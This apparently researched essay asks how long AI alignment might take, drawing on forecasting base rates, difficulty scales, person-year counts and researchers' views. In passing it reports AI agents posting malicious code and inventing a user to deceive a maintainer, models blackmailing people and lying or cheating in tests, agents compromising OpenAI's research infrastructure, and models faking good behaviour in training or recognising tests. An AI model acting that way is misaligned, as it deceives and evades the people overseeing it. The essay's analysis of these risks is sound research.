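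Forecasts made in 2026 have become outdated even faster. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, when FRI began asking a panel of experts to predict the figure for the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the increase expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks. The same experts nevertheless gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

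ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows how quickly AI can now close a gap with human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The adapted result shows what the model can do with suitable tools, and the standard results are better for comparing models. On either setup, most of the gap closed in eight months.

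These errors matter for alignment whether or not alignment research also speeds up. If a forecast puts AI progress too late, the time available for alignment looks longer than it is. A research director who planned around the 2022 survey lost thirteen years of expected time when the next survey came out.

### Which half of the record fits alignment?

Some people expect alignment to progress as fast as AI has recently, because alignment research is a kind of machine learning research. Alignment researchers train models, run experiments on them and write code. By the end of 2025, the best AI had passed the human experts' baseline on RE-Bench, a benchmark of such work.

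Language is better evidence for this view than any of these tests. In their 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell called a problem ill-structured if its goal was vague, if its essential variables were words instead of numbers, or if no practical method of computing an answer existed. One of their examples was an executive drafting a policy on sick leave. Such tasks were beyond any computer for decades, but a language model can now draft the policy in seconds. Examples of human text and rewards for helpful answers were enough to train it, so nobody had to define good writing. "Do what the developers intend" is also a vague goal, and the same approach may work on it. The revenue figures support this to some extent, since customers pay for help with ordinary work that has no official score.

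Others reply that AI has improved fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer. McCarthy and colleagues called such problems well-defined in 1955. FrontierMath uses problems of this kind, and cybersecurity competitions also show clearly whether an attack has worked. A developer can have a model attempt such a task a huge number of times and reward the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench consists of "clean" tasks with good feedback, unlike real AI research.

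Much of alignment has no such check, and the goblin episode at OpenAI shows why one may be hard to create. The company scored its models for playfulness, and their scores were improving. The score itself was faulty, so training harder on it would have made the goblin habit worse. People noticed the habit because goblins are easy to spot. People can also read a sick-leave policy and decide whether it is any good, which is how human judgment came to replace an automatic check in training language models. Human judgment may not work for a system more capable than its judges, or for one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

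AI researchers mostly regard alignment as harder than other problems in AI. In a survey, Grace and colleagues summarised the alignment problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and asked how it compared with other problems in the field. Some 36% of respondents called it harder and another 21% much harder. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. These answers deserve some weight, but respondents to the same survey also predicted that a Millennium Prize solution was 27 years away. Ranking alignment by difficulty also doesn't show how long it will take, since it could be harder than most problems in AI and still be solved quickly if all of them are.

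The reply about checking is the stronger argument for the parts of alignment that nobody can yet score, but researchers can score other parts. For example, they can plant a flaw in a model and count how often a detection method finds it, or measure how often a model obeys a forbidden request. This work should progress at roughly AI's recent pace. But these tests don't show whether a method will still work on much more capable systems. On that question, the field is closer to where computer vision was in 1966, with demonstrations on simple cases and no agreement about what the hard part is.

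An invented example shows how much a project's length can depend on the share of the work that researchers can score. Suppose a ten-year plan has two parts that must be done in sequence. The part researchers can score takes half as long as planned, and the rest takes 3.9 times as long, the same overrun as computer chess. If they can score nine years of the work, the plan takes 4.5 + 3.9 = 8.4 years. If they can score only five, it takes 2.5 + 19.5 = 22 years, and finishing all the scorable work instantly would save only another 2.5 years.

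## If alignment is an open research problem, how long do such problems take?

The part of alignment that nobody can yet score looks more like an open problem in mathematics than an engineering project. An open problem may have no solution, which isn't a risk for a company that orders a bridge or a payroll system. For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible.

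Progress on a research problem is also harder to see than progress on a bridge. The problem can look untouched until shortly before someone solves it, and what looks like progress may lead nowhere. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to check it for every n up to four million. The following year Andrew Wiles completed a proof that did not use those checks.

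Open research problems rarely have schedules, so most have no overrun ratio. A forecaster can still ask how long similar problems stayed open, and how much the failures so far should lower the estimated chance of success soon.

### Christiano's case that very hard problems are rare

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a hopeful forecast of this kind in August 2019, when he worked on safety at OpenAI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he considers algorithm problems written down at random. Many would be provably impossible. Of the possible ones, many would take a year of effort, and many of the others would take ten years or a hundred.

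Christiano thought problems were rarely solvable but only with a huge effort. One of his exceptions was factoring, or splitting a large number into primes, but even there researchers have found a long series of slightly better methods. He thought it was rarer still for a first working solution to exist but be incredibly hard to find.

He also thought that early failure was weak evidence of difficulty. In his experience, researchers often fail in their first few attempts at a problem and then solve it after about ten years of effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano objected that few serious candidate solutions had failed because hardly any existed. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, with no further engineering needed, though he warned that all his numbers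 were "very made up".

His argument works best for precisely stated ("clean") problems. He said that a messier problem is less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of work. Much of alignment is messy in this sense because its goal is vague. If alignment turns out to be a long list of awkward tasks, the records of software and chemical plant projects are a better guide to how long it will take than the history of algorithms.

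Christiano's forecast was also about a smaller problem than some people have in mind. He asked only whether an AI system would be trying to do what its builders wanted, and he expected each generation to help align the next. He relied mainly on his own experience, which probably makes problems look easier than they are, because researchers tend to choose problems they think they can finish.

Experts still disagree about whether alignment is one of the rare exceptions. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of today's institutions. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

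### His view in 2026

Christiano has since become far more worried. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By "takeover" he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as putting the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

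Two months earlier, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had estimated the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. These overall estimates allow for the chance that development slows down, which the coin flip doesn't. But his one-year estimate does seem to have risen. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published in mid-November, he told Patel (2026) that it was closer to 10% than to 1%.

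Christiano gave two main reasons in his September statement. The first is that AI systems may soon automate AI research. He thinks six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade or so, and that this would produce superintelligence. The second is that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Recent incidents persuaded him that this danger isn't just theoretical.

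In Toronto, he described one of these incidents. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then invented another user to help persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. In 2019 Christiano had said he would change his mind if AI systems deceived people despite modest efforts to prevent it.

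Neither reason conflicts with what Christiano said in 2019 about algorithm problems. Alignment could still need only ten years of effort, but that is too long if superintelligence arrives in one year. He now gives that a one-in-three chance if nobody slows down. But he also refers to the "continued difficulty of alignment". By Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while AI research is accelerating. In 2019 he hoped people might finish the work before it was needed.

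### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures offer a rough test of Christiano's prior, his expectation before looking at the details of alignment. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) analyzed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using the dates they were posed and settled. She included the unsolved ones by using a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The results closely fit a curve on which half of conjectures are still open after 117 years.

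Hisano and Sornette had done similar work in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), using 144 conjectures, also from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled. They could not rule out the simplest model, in which mathematicians settle about 1% of the open conjectures each year.

| Years since someone posed the conjecture | Settled, half-life of 117 years | Settled, 1% a year |
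|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% |
| 25 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 45% | 63% |

Both curves are far more pessimistic than Christiano's prior. On either of them, at most one conjecture in ten falls within ten years.

But people remember conjectures partly because they are hard. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 questions and answer 900 within ten years. Few of those 900 will become famous, and the list on Wikipedia will come mostly from the other 100. Hisano and Sornette think their data are probably missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Bergal also points to a bias in the other direction, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it.

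The number of mathematicians has also changed. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, and concluded that this growth essentially hides the true distribution of waiting times. They still estimated a 41% chance that by 2024 someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A steady 1% chance a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, but only 11% over the 12 years that remained when they wrote. Nobody settled it by 2024. The pace may now be changing again, since AI has started to settle old conjectures, including one from 1939 that an Anthropic model refuted in July 2026, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

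The selection problem matters less for alignment than it first appears. Like the famous conjectures, alignment has already gone unsolved through some years of work, so it isn't a random new question, though very few people worked on it for much of that time. What counts as an answer also differs. Hisano and Sornette counted a conjecture as solved if someone proved it wrong. A proof that alignment was impossible would settle the question too, but it wouldn't give developers a safe system.

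### What 25 years of failure implies

A forecaster can also work from the failures themselves. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a way to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the same mathematics applies to other research goals. It treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If p is the chance the forecaster would have given the first trial, then after n failures:

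chance of success at the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

The forecaster in effect starts with 1/p imaginary trials, one of them a success. If p = 1/2, that is two imaginary trials, so after 25 real failures the record is one success in 27 trials. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/27, or 3.7%. The version with p = 1/2 is Laplace's rule of succession, which he proposed to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

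The chance of success within ten years is one minus the product of the chances of failing in each year. With p = 1/2, the product is 26/27 × 27/28 × … × 35/36, which simplifies to 26/36, so the chance of success is 10/36, or about 28%. With p = 1/100, the product is 124/134 and the chance of success is about 7%.

| First-year chance, p | Even chance of success within about | Chance next year, after 25 failures | Chance within ten years |
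|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 year | 3.7% | 28% |
| 1/10 | 10 years | 2.9% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 100 years | 0.8% | 7% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% |

The easiest way to choose p is to use the second column, which shows how long the forecaster would have thought, at the start, it would take to reach an even chance of success. Davidson considers 1/2 implausibly high for AGI, because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. He prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based partly on other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Someone who shared Christiano's view in 2019 might choose about 1/10 for alignment.

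The table also shows that early failure is strong evidence that a problem isn't easy, but weak evidence about whether it will take a century. For someone who started with p = 1/2, 25 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year from 50% to 3.7%. For someone who started with p = 1/100, they reduce it only from 1% to 0.8%.

These figures assume that a solution exists. Davidson's central case gives a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and making the same allowance here sharply lowers the optimist's estimate. With p = 1/2, a solvable problem has only a 1 in 26 chance of remaining unsolved for 25 years. After 25 years without a solution, the probability that the problem is impossible therefore rises from 10% to 74%, and the chance of success within the next ten years is 7% instead of 28%. With p = 1/100, the probability of impossibility rises only to 12%, and the chance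 of success stays at about 7%.

So a forecaster who thinks problems are usually either impossible or quick to solve should become pessimistic if a problem stays unsolved for a long time. Christiano anticipated part of this in 2019, when he said that if alignment proved really hard, the most likely reason was that every clean version of the problem was impossible. He didn't think this would necessarily be a disaster, because a method that almost always worked might still be possible.

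### Years or person-years

The example above counts calendar years, but a forecaster could count person-years instead. If p = 1/2 and there have been many past trials, the chance of success is very close to future effort divided by total effort, past and future. If future effort equals all past effort, the chance is therefore about one half, however long the field has existed.

Suppose a field has used 2,000 person-years over 25 years and now employs 500 people. At that size, it will double its total effort in four years. If we count person-years with p = 1/2, it has a 50% chance of success in that time and a 71% chance within ten years. If we count calendar years with the same p, the chances are 13% and 28%. The gap is so large because the field has grown, so the years when it had very few people make up most of the calendar count but little of the person-year count.

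Using p = 1/2 for person-years is even less plausible than using it for calendar years, because it implies that one researcher had an even chance of solving the whole problem in the first year. If a forecaster would have given even odds of a solution within the first 10,000 person-years, doubling the past effort gives only a 14% chance of success, and ten years of work by 500 people gives 29%.

Davidson's forecasts of AGI also depended heavily on what he counted as a trial. His central estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting the computing power used to develop AI. He expected researchers and computing power to grow quickly, so counting either one put many more trials into the years to 2036. He also defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total so far, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years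 raises the chance of success only as much as going from 100 to 200. This allows for later researchers adding less than early ones.

For alignment, the right unit depends on what limits progress. Person-years make sense if the field mainly needs more people to try more ideas. Calendar years are better if each step has to wait for the one before. If researchers learn mostly by studying new, more capable models, each generation of models should count as a trial. We can't tell from the formula which of these is right.

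The starting date also matters, at least when p is high. If serious work on alignment began only ten years ago, the chance of success within the next ten years is 48% instead of 28% with p = 1/2, and 8% instead of 7% with p = 1/100.

Davidson acknowledges that it is unrealistic to treat research as a series of identical, independent trials, but argues that the method needs only a reasonable spread of probability over the total effort required. He also tried versions in which researchers must reach several goals in turn. These gave lower chances of success in the first decades, as one would expect for alignment if it needs several discoveries in order.

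### Fifty years before flight, or two

In 1901, after disappointing tests with a glider, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Yudkowsky has used the story to argue that powerful AI could arrive while its builders still think it is decades away. More hopeful writers apply it to alignment, arguing that researchers who feel stuck may be close to a solution.

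The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that alignment is decades away because it feels that way. But it can't by itself raise the probability that a solution is near, because researchers also feel stuck when the solution really is decades away. Suppose that ten of 100 open problems will be solved within five years, and that researchers feel stuck on nine of those ten and 81 of the other 90. A problem they feel stuck on then has a 10% chance of being solved within five years, the same as a problem picked at random from all 100.

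Feeling stuck would be a hopeful sign only if it were more common just before a breakthrough than at other times. It is probably less common then, since some researchers notice when they are getting close. If they felt stuck on only seven of the ten problems that were about to be solved, the chance that a problem on which they felt stuck was about to be solved would drop to 8%.

People also repeat Wilbur Wright's remark because he was memorably wrong. They rarely retell the forecasts of researchers who thought a solution was fifty years away and were right, and the fusion physicists of the 1950s were mostly too optimistic. The Wrights' next step is more informative than Wilbur's pessimism. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes, because the published figures they had relied on seemed wrong. An observer who knew about those measurements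 would have had a reason to shorten the forecast. For alignment, the equivalent would be a new way to measure whether a method will still work on more capable systems.

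## What estimates exist for alignment itself, and how have they fared?

An overrun ratio is no use without an estimate to multiply, and few alignment researchers have written one down. Most who discuss the size of the problem rate its difficulty on a scale instead. One researcher has tried to estimate how many person-years the work would take, and OpenAI has announced dates.

### Five marks on a graph

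In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a graph of how hard alignment might be, with five levels marked on the horizontal axis: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. A curve showed Anthropic's expectations across these levels, with substantial weight on the hard end. Olah argued that research can be worthwhile even if nobody knows which level is right, because each advance improves the odds in slightly harder cases than the one before.

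Some people read the axis as a measure of total work, so alignment at the Apollo mark would take about as many person-years as Apollo did, whatever the work involved. Others read it as describing the kind of problem. Steam engineers improved machines that already ran, and Apollo's managers had a long list of tasks and the money to hire people for them. Mathematicians working on P versus NP seem to be missing an idea that they can't get by hiring more people.

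These readings put the marks in different orders. By one rough count, mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP since 1971, while rocketry through Apollo took about 3.5 million. P versus NP therefore belongs near the easy end if the axis measures work so far, and beyond Apollo only if it measures how little extra money and staff would help. A forecaster who puts alignment near Apollo can use the records of large engineering projects, but one who puts it near P versus NP has only the record of open conjectures, which is much less informative.

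Neither reading gives a length of time. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most…*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes measuring difficulty by the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if it refused to build any AGI until it was more than 95% confident. That would be the most useful figure for a schedule, but nobody can observe it while developers aren't waiting for that level of confidence. A low mark on the scale isn't necessarily reassuring, since *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even that much difficulty could be fatal.

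### Ranking by what would work

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines levels of difficulty using techniques instead of Olah's historical projects. Each level corresponds to the least powerful technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems that could change the world on a large scale.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, because capable systems do the common-sense version of what people ask |
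| 2 | Training on people's ratings of a model's answers |
| 3 | Adding ratings from AI systems to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems researching better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects what happens inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that developers can still contain |
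| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments would come too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

From level 4 onwards, good behaviour in tests is no longer enough, because a model may have learned to please its supervisors instead of doing what they intend. From level 8 onwards, systems suddenly become so capable that the earlier methods stop working. In 2023 the scale's author rated developers' current techniques at between levels 2 and 3, and saw substantial research on levels 4 to 6.

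This scale has one clear advantage over Olah's: experiments can provide evidence about it. If models trained on people's ratings keep deceiving their supervisors despite careful work, level 2 becomes less likely. On Olah's scale, no comparable observation would show that alignment isn't like a steam engine.

But the levels only give an order, so a forecaster can't multiply level 5 by an overrun ratio of 1.4 and get level 7. The scale's author suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, and doesn't know how hard each technique will be to develop. Inspecting a model's internal workings comes later on the scale than supervising work that people can't judge, but it might turn out to be easier.

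People who agree about every technique can also choose different levels because they have different goals. Someone who wants a method that works on every possible system, however intelligent, will choose a high level, while someone who only wants to align a system good enough to take over alignment research may choose a lower one.

### Counting person-years

In early 2026 an alignment researcher tried to put numbers on Olah's marks. The researcher asked language models to estimate three quantities:

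| Field | What the count covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | Only people who worked mainly on safety, from thermodynamics to boiler inspection | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | All work that led to the Moon landings, starting with the rocket equation | About 3.5 million |
| Alignment and AI safety, 2001–2026 | Full-time researchers, plus a share of the time of part-time ones | 3,600–27,000 |

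For alignment, the models scaled up a published count of full-time safety researchers to include academics, independent researchers and people who worked on safety part-time. The lowest figure in any of their ranges was 3,500 and the highest was 26,000. The researcher added 100 to 1,200 for relevant work on how neural networks learn and used the whole span, with the geometric mean of about 10,000 as its midpoint.

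The next step was to check how far the older fields had got after as much work as alignment has had. Work on steam engines reached the low count for alignment in about 1870. Engineers had good safety valves by then, and inspectors had been examining boilers for about a decade, but 75–88% of the work remained. Steam engine work reached the high count in 1895 or later, when the job was nearly finished. Rocketry reached the same totals between 1945 and 1954, when the best rockets could fly about 200 miles and NASA didn't yet exist.

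The researcher judged that alignment today looks less finished than steam engine safety did at the equivalent point, and more finished than rocketry did. It should therefore need more work than steam engine safety and less than Apollo. The researcher also guessed that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the routine work. Dividing the work so far by the share completed gives a total:

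| Work so far (person-years) | Total if 20% is done | Total if 10% is done |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 27,000 | 135,000 | 270,000 |

Only the smallest of these totals falls within the range for steam engine safety, and the largest is less than a tenth of the figure for Apollo.

### How much weight the count can bear

The inputs are very rough. For alignment work so far, one range from Anthropic's Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. The ranges don't overlap, mostly because the models scaled up the published count by different amounts. The steam engine figure also has a problem, because it includes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors over 45 years, or 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, while the total for the whole field is only 15,000 to 30,000. Either there must have been far fewer inspectors for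 much of that time, or the total is too low.

The conclusion still holds despite these errors, mainly because it is so broad. If 10,000 person-years of work have been done, the total work needed for alignment falls between that of the steam engine and Apollo as long as the share completed is between 0.3% and 33%. This hundredfold range makes the forecast hard to get wrong, but also not much help in setting a budget.

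The two historical counts also differ in scope. The steam engine count includes only safety work, while the Apollo count includes all the work of reaching the Moon, because the researcher couldn't separate out the safety work. If a tenth of the Apollo work was for safety, counting only that tenth would lower the count to 350,000 person-years, not far above the largest total in the table.

Another difficulty is that a person-year achieves more today than it did in 1850. The researcher replied that the guess of 10% rests mostly on progress in the past five years or so, which already reflects modern tools. That is a fair defence of the totals, but it doesn't justify the comparison with steam engine safety. If one modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones, a total of 100,000 would equal 300,000 Victorian person-years, and alignment would be ten to twenty times the size of steam engine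 safety instead of three to seven times.

The share of the work completed matters most, and it is the least certain input. The researcher called it a gut feeling and supported it with a long list of recent advances. Language models learned a great deal from text about human values, which researchers had once thought nearly impossible to specify. Researchers can now often trace a model's repeated misbehaviour to a cause inside the model, and they can build misaligned models to test their methods on. This is real progress, but a list of finished tasks doesn't show how many are left. Someone who thinks alignment lacks a key idea could accept the whole list and still put the share close to zero.

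The estimate is crude, but it can be multiplied by an overrun ratio. The field has been growing by about 20% a year. If that continues, the total work done also grows by 20% a year, and alignment would take about 13 years to go from 10% to 100% complete, or about nine years from 20%. The researcher hoped that alignment would be finished within five years, but at this rate it would be 25–50% complete by then, or 40–80% complete if the field grew by 50% a year.

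Now suppose the estimate of total work is too low by half, as the earliest cost estimates for RAND's chemical plants were on average.

| | Work as estimated, 10% done | Twice the work, 5% done |
|---|---|---|
| Field grows 20% a year | 13 years | 16 years |
| Field stops growing | 45 years | 95 years |

If the work turns out to be twice the estimate, a growing field needs only three or four more years, because most of the extra work gets done when the field is largest. If the field stopped growing and kept adding a fifth of today's total each year, it would need 50 more years. The faster schedule assumes that the work divides freely among people and that the field can grow to about twenty times its present size without new recruits becoming less useful. If progress depends on an idea no one has had yet, neither row applies.

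### Has the hard part started?

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, gives a reason to doubt that the share completed is as high as 10%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard.

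One of those problems is supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. People can still read what today's models do and judge whether it is acceptable. When they find a fault, they can correct it and check again. With a more capable system, they could miss the fault, and they would have no reliable answers to test their methods against. Hubinger thinks this problem hasn't really arrived yet.

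The other is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it keeps doing so where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. In 2025 he revised only the first estimate.

| How misalignment might arise | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
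| Reward training brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reward training on long real-world tasks creates a system with goals of its own | 20–25% | No new figure |

He lowered the first figure because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors, even as developers made them much larger.

A persona is a character that a language model can imitate. Researchers have already seen misaligned personas, including in models that blackmailed people in test scenarios. These were easy to catch because the models wrote out their intentions in their reasoning. Hubinger suspects that this sort of behaviour comes from fiction about AI. Weak models are bad at imitating a superintelligent schemer, so training does little to favour that persona. More capable models could imitate one well enough for training to favour it, and it would be much harder to catch.

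Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so this training could reward a model for seeking both. A model that had acquired its own goals would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers wouldn't change those goals. When Hubinger wrote, developers had done little training on long tasks, so he could infer almost nothing from the absence of the problem.

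His revision therefore lowered the smallest of the three risks. If we take the midpoint of each range, treat the risks as independent and leave the other two unchanged, the combined probability falls from about 37% to 34%. On Olah's scale, Hubinger thinks alignment would be trivial or as hard as building the steam engine if developers only had to remove faults they could easily detect. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

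If he is right, the 10–20% figure could be correct for the known work but far too high for the whole job. Suppose the known tasks need 50,000 person-years and the tasks researchers haven't yet discovered need another 500,000. The 10,000 person-years already completed would be 20% of the known work but less than 2% of the total. The chemical companies in RAND's study made this kind of error when they estimated the cost of a plant before they knew what equipment it needed.

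A reasonable reply is that the easy part has been informative too. Before language models, many researchers expected any highly capable AI to pursue its goal ruthlessly. The systems developers built behave more like the people whose writing they learned from. This failed prediction should lower confidence in other predictions from the same school of thought. It is weaker evidence against the third risk in the table, because Hubinger worries that a large amount of a different kind of training would change what the models are like.

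### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who runs alignment research at Anthropic, agrees with Hubinger about what remains to be done but is more optimistic than he has ever been. His main evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is how quickly the company's models improved during 2025. Early that year he was nervous because models that had been through a lot of reward training, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, were lying or cheating in tests. He wrote an internal memo about it that he says "didn't age well".

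Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI model try to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down unless it harms people. A third model judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better than the models Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one serious type of misbehaviour to "essentially 0". OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period.

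The models might have seemed better aligned only because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers checked for this by examining the models' internals. They also removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness had some effect but can't explain most of the improvement, although he can't speak for other companies' models.

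Leike also reports that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't know why. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

His optimism depends on a smaller goal than aligning a superintelligence directly. He argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In terms of the ten levels, this requires a technique that works on a human-level researcher, rather than on everything. That could enormously reduce the number of years people would have to work on the problem, but the rest of the work would still have to be done.

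*No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes others who have become more hopeful. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. He expects progress to be smooth and new models to be very expensive, so no single model should gain a decisive advantage, and developers should be able to learn from many mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

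Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also thinks that aligned AI is possible, but he told an interviewer that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the standard people expect of nuclear reactors. If so, much work could remain after researchers know how to align AI. That happened with steam engines, where much of the effort went into inspecting boilers long after engineers had worked out how to stop them exploding.

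The hopeful assessments date from around the beginning of 2026, and later events have counted against them. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In the autumn, Paul Christiano raised his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover. These events show that reducing misbehaviour in one company's tests didn't bring it under control across the industry, though they don't refute Leike's results, which concern different models. Dalrymple's estimate fell by more than four-fifths and Christiano's rose within months, and probabilities that change this much in a year are weak guides to how much work is left.

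### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

Few developers have set a target date for alignment itself, but OpenAI did so on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, said their new team would aim to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded that month, puts the deadline in mid-2027.

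The plan was more like a proper project than most statements about alignment are. Its intermediate goal was to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, which would then do much of the remaining work. To align that first system, the team would develop training that didn't depend on people being able to judge every answer, search the model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and then test whether the whole process caught models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years.

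Under its definition of success, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This demanding standard prevents a company from declaring success by itself, but it could also delay the finish by years if the experts kept disagreeing.

The plan involved very little human work. The team had about 25 people when it ended, and at that size it would have supplied 100 person-years over four years. The person-year estimate above, using its midpoint for the work so far, implies that between 40,000 and 90,000 person-years remain. Both figures can be right only if AI does nearly all the work, or if the core technical challenges are a very small part of the job.

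OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a steady share each year or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It told Axios, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

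This project is better described as abandoned than as late. The team ended after about ten of its 48 months, and on 5 December 2026 the deadline was still seven months away. One could argue that the project continues, since OpenAI still does alignment research and Leike pursues a similar goal at Anthropic, and that it will be late only if the problem is still unsolved in July 2027. But the original team and its budget are gone. After the resignations, OpenAI's leaders said they would put more emphasis on testing the models they were developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

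If a well-funded team had spent six years on a four-year plan, we could have concluded that its members underestimated the problem. We can learn very little about how hard alignment is from the Superalignment team's fate, and rather more about whether a company will keep paying for the work. The nearest parallel is the American fusion plan of 1976, which the government never fully funded. Records of finished projects leave out cases like these, so a forecast for alignment needs a separate probability that the people doing the work will stop.

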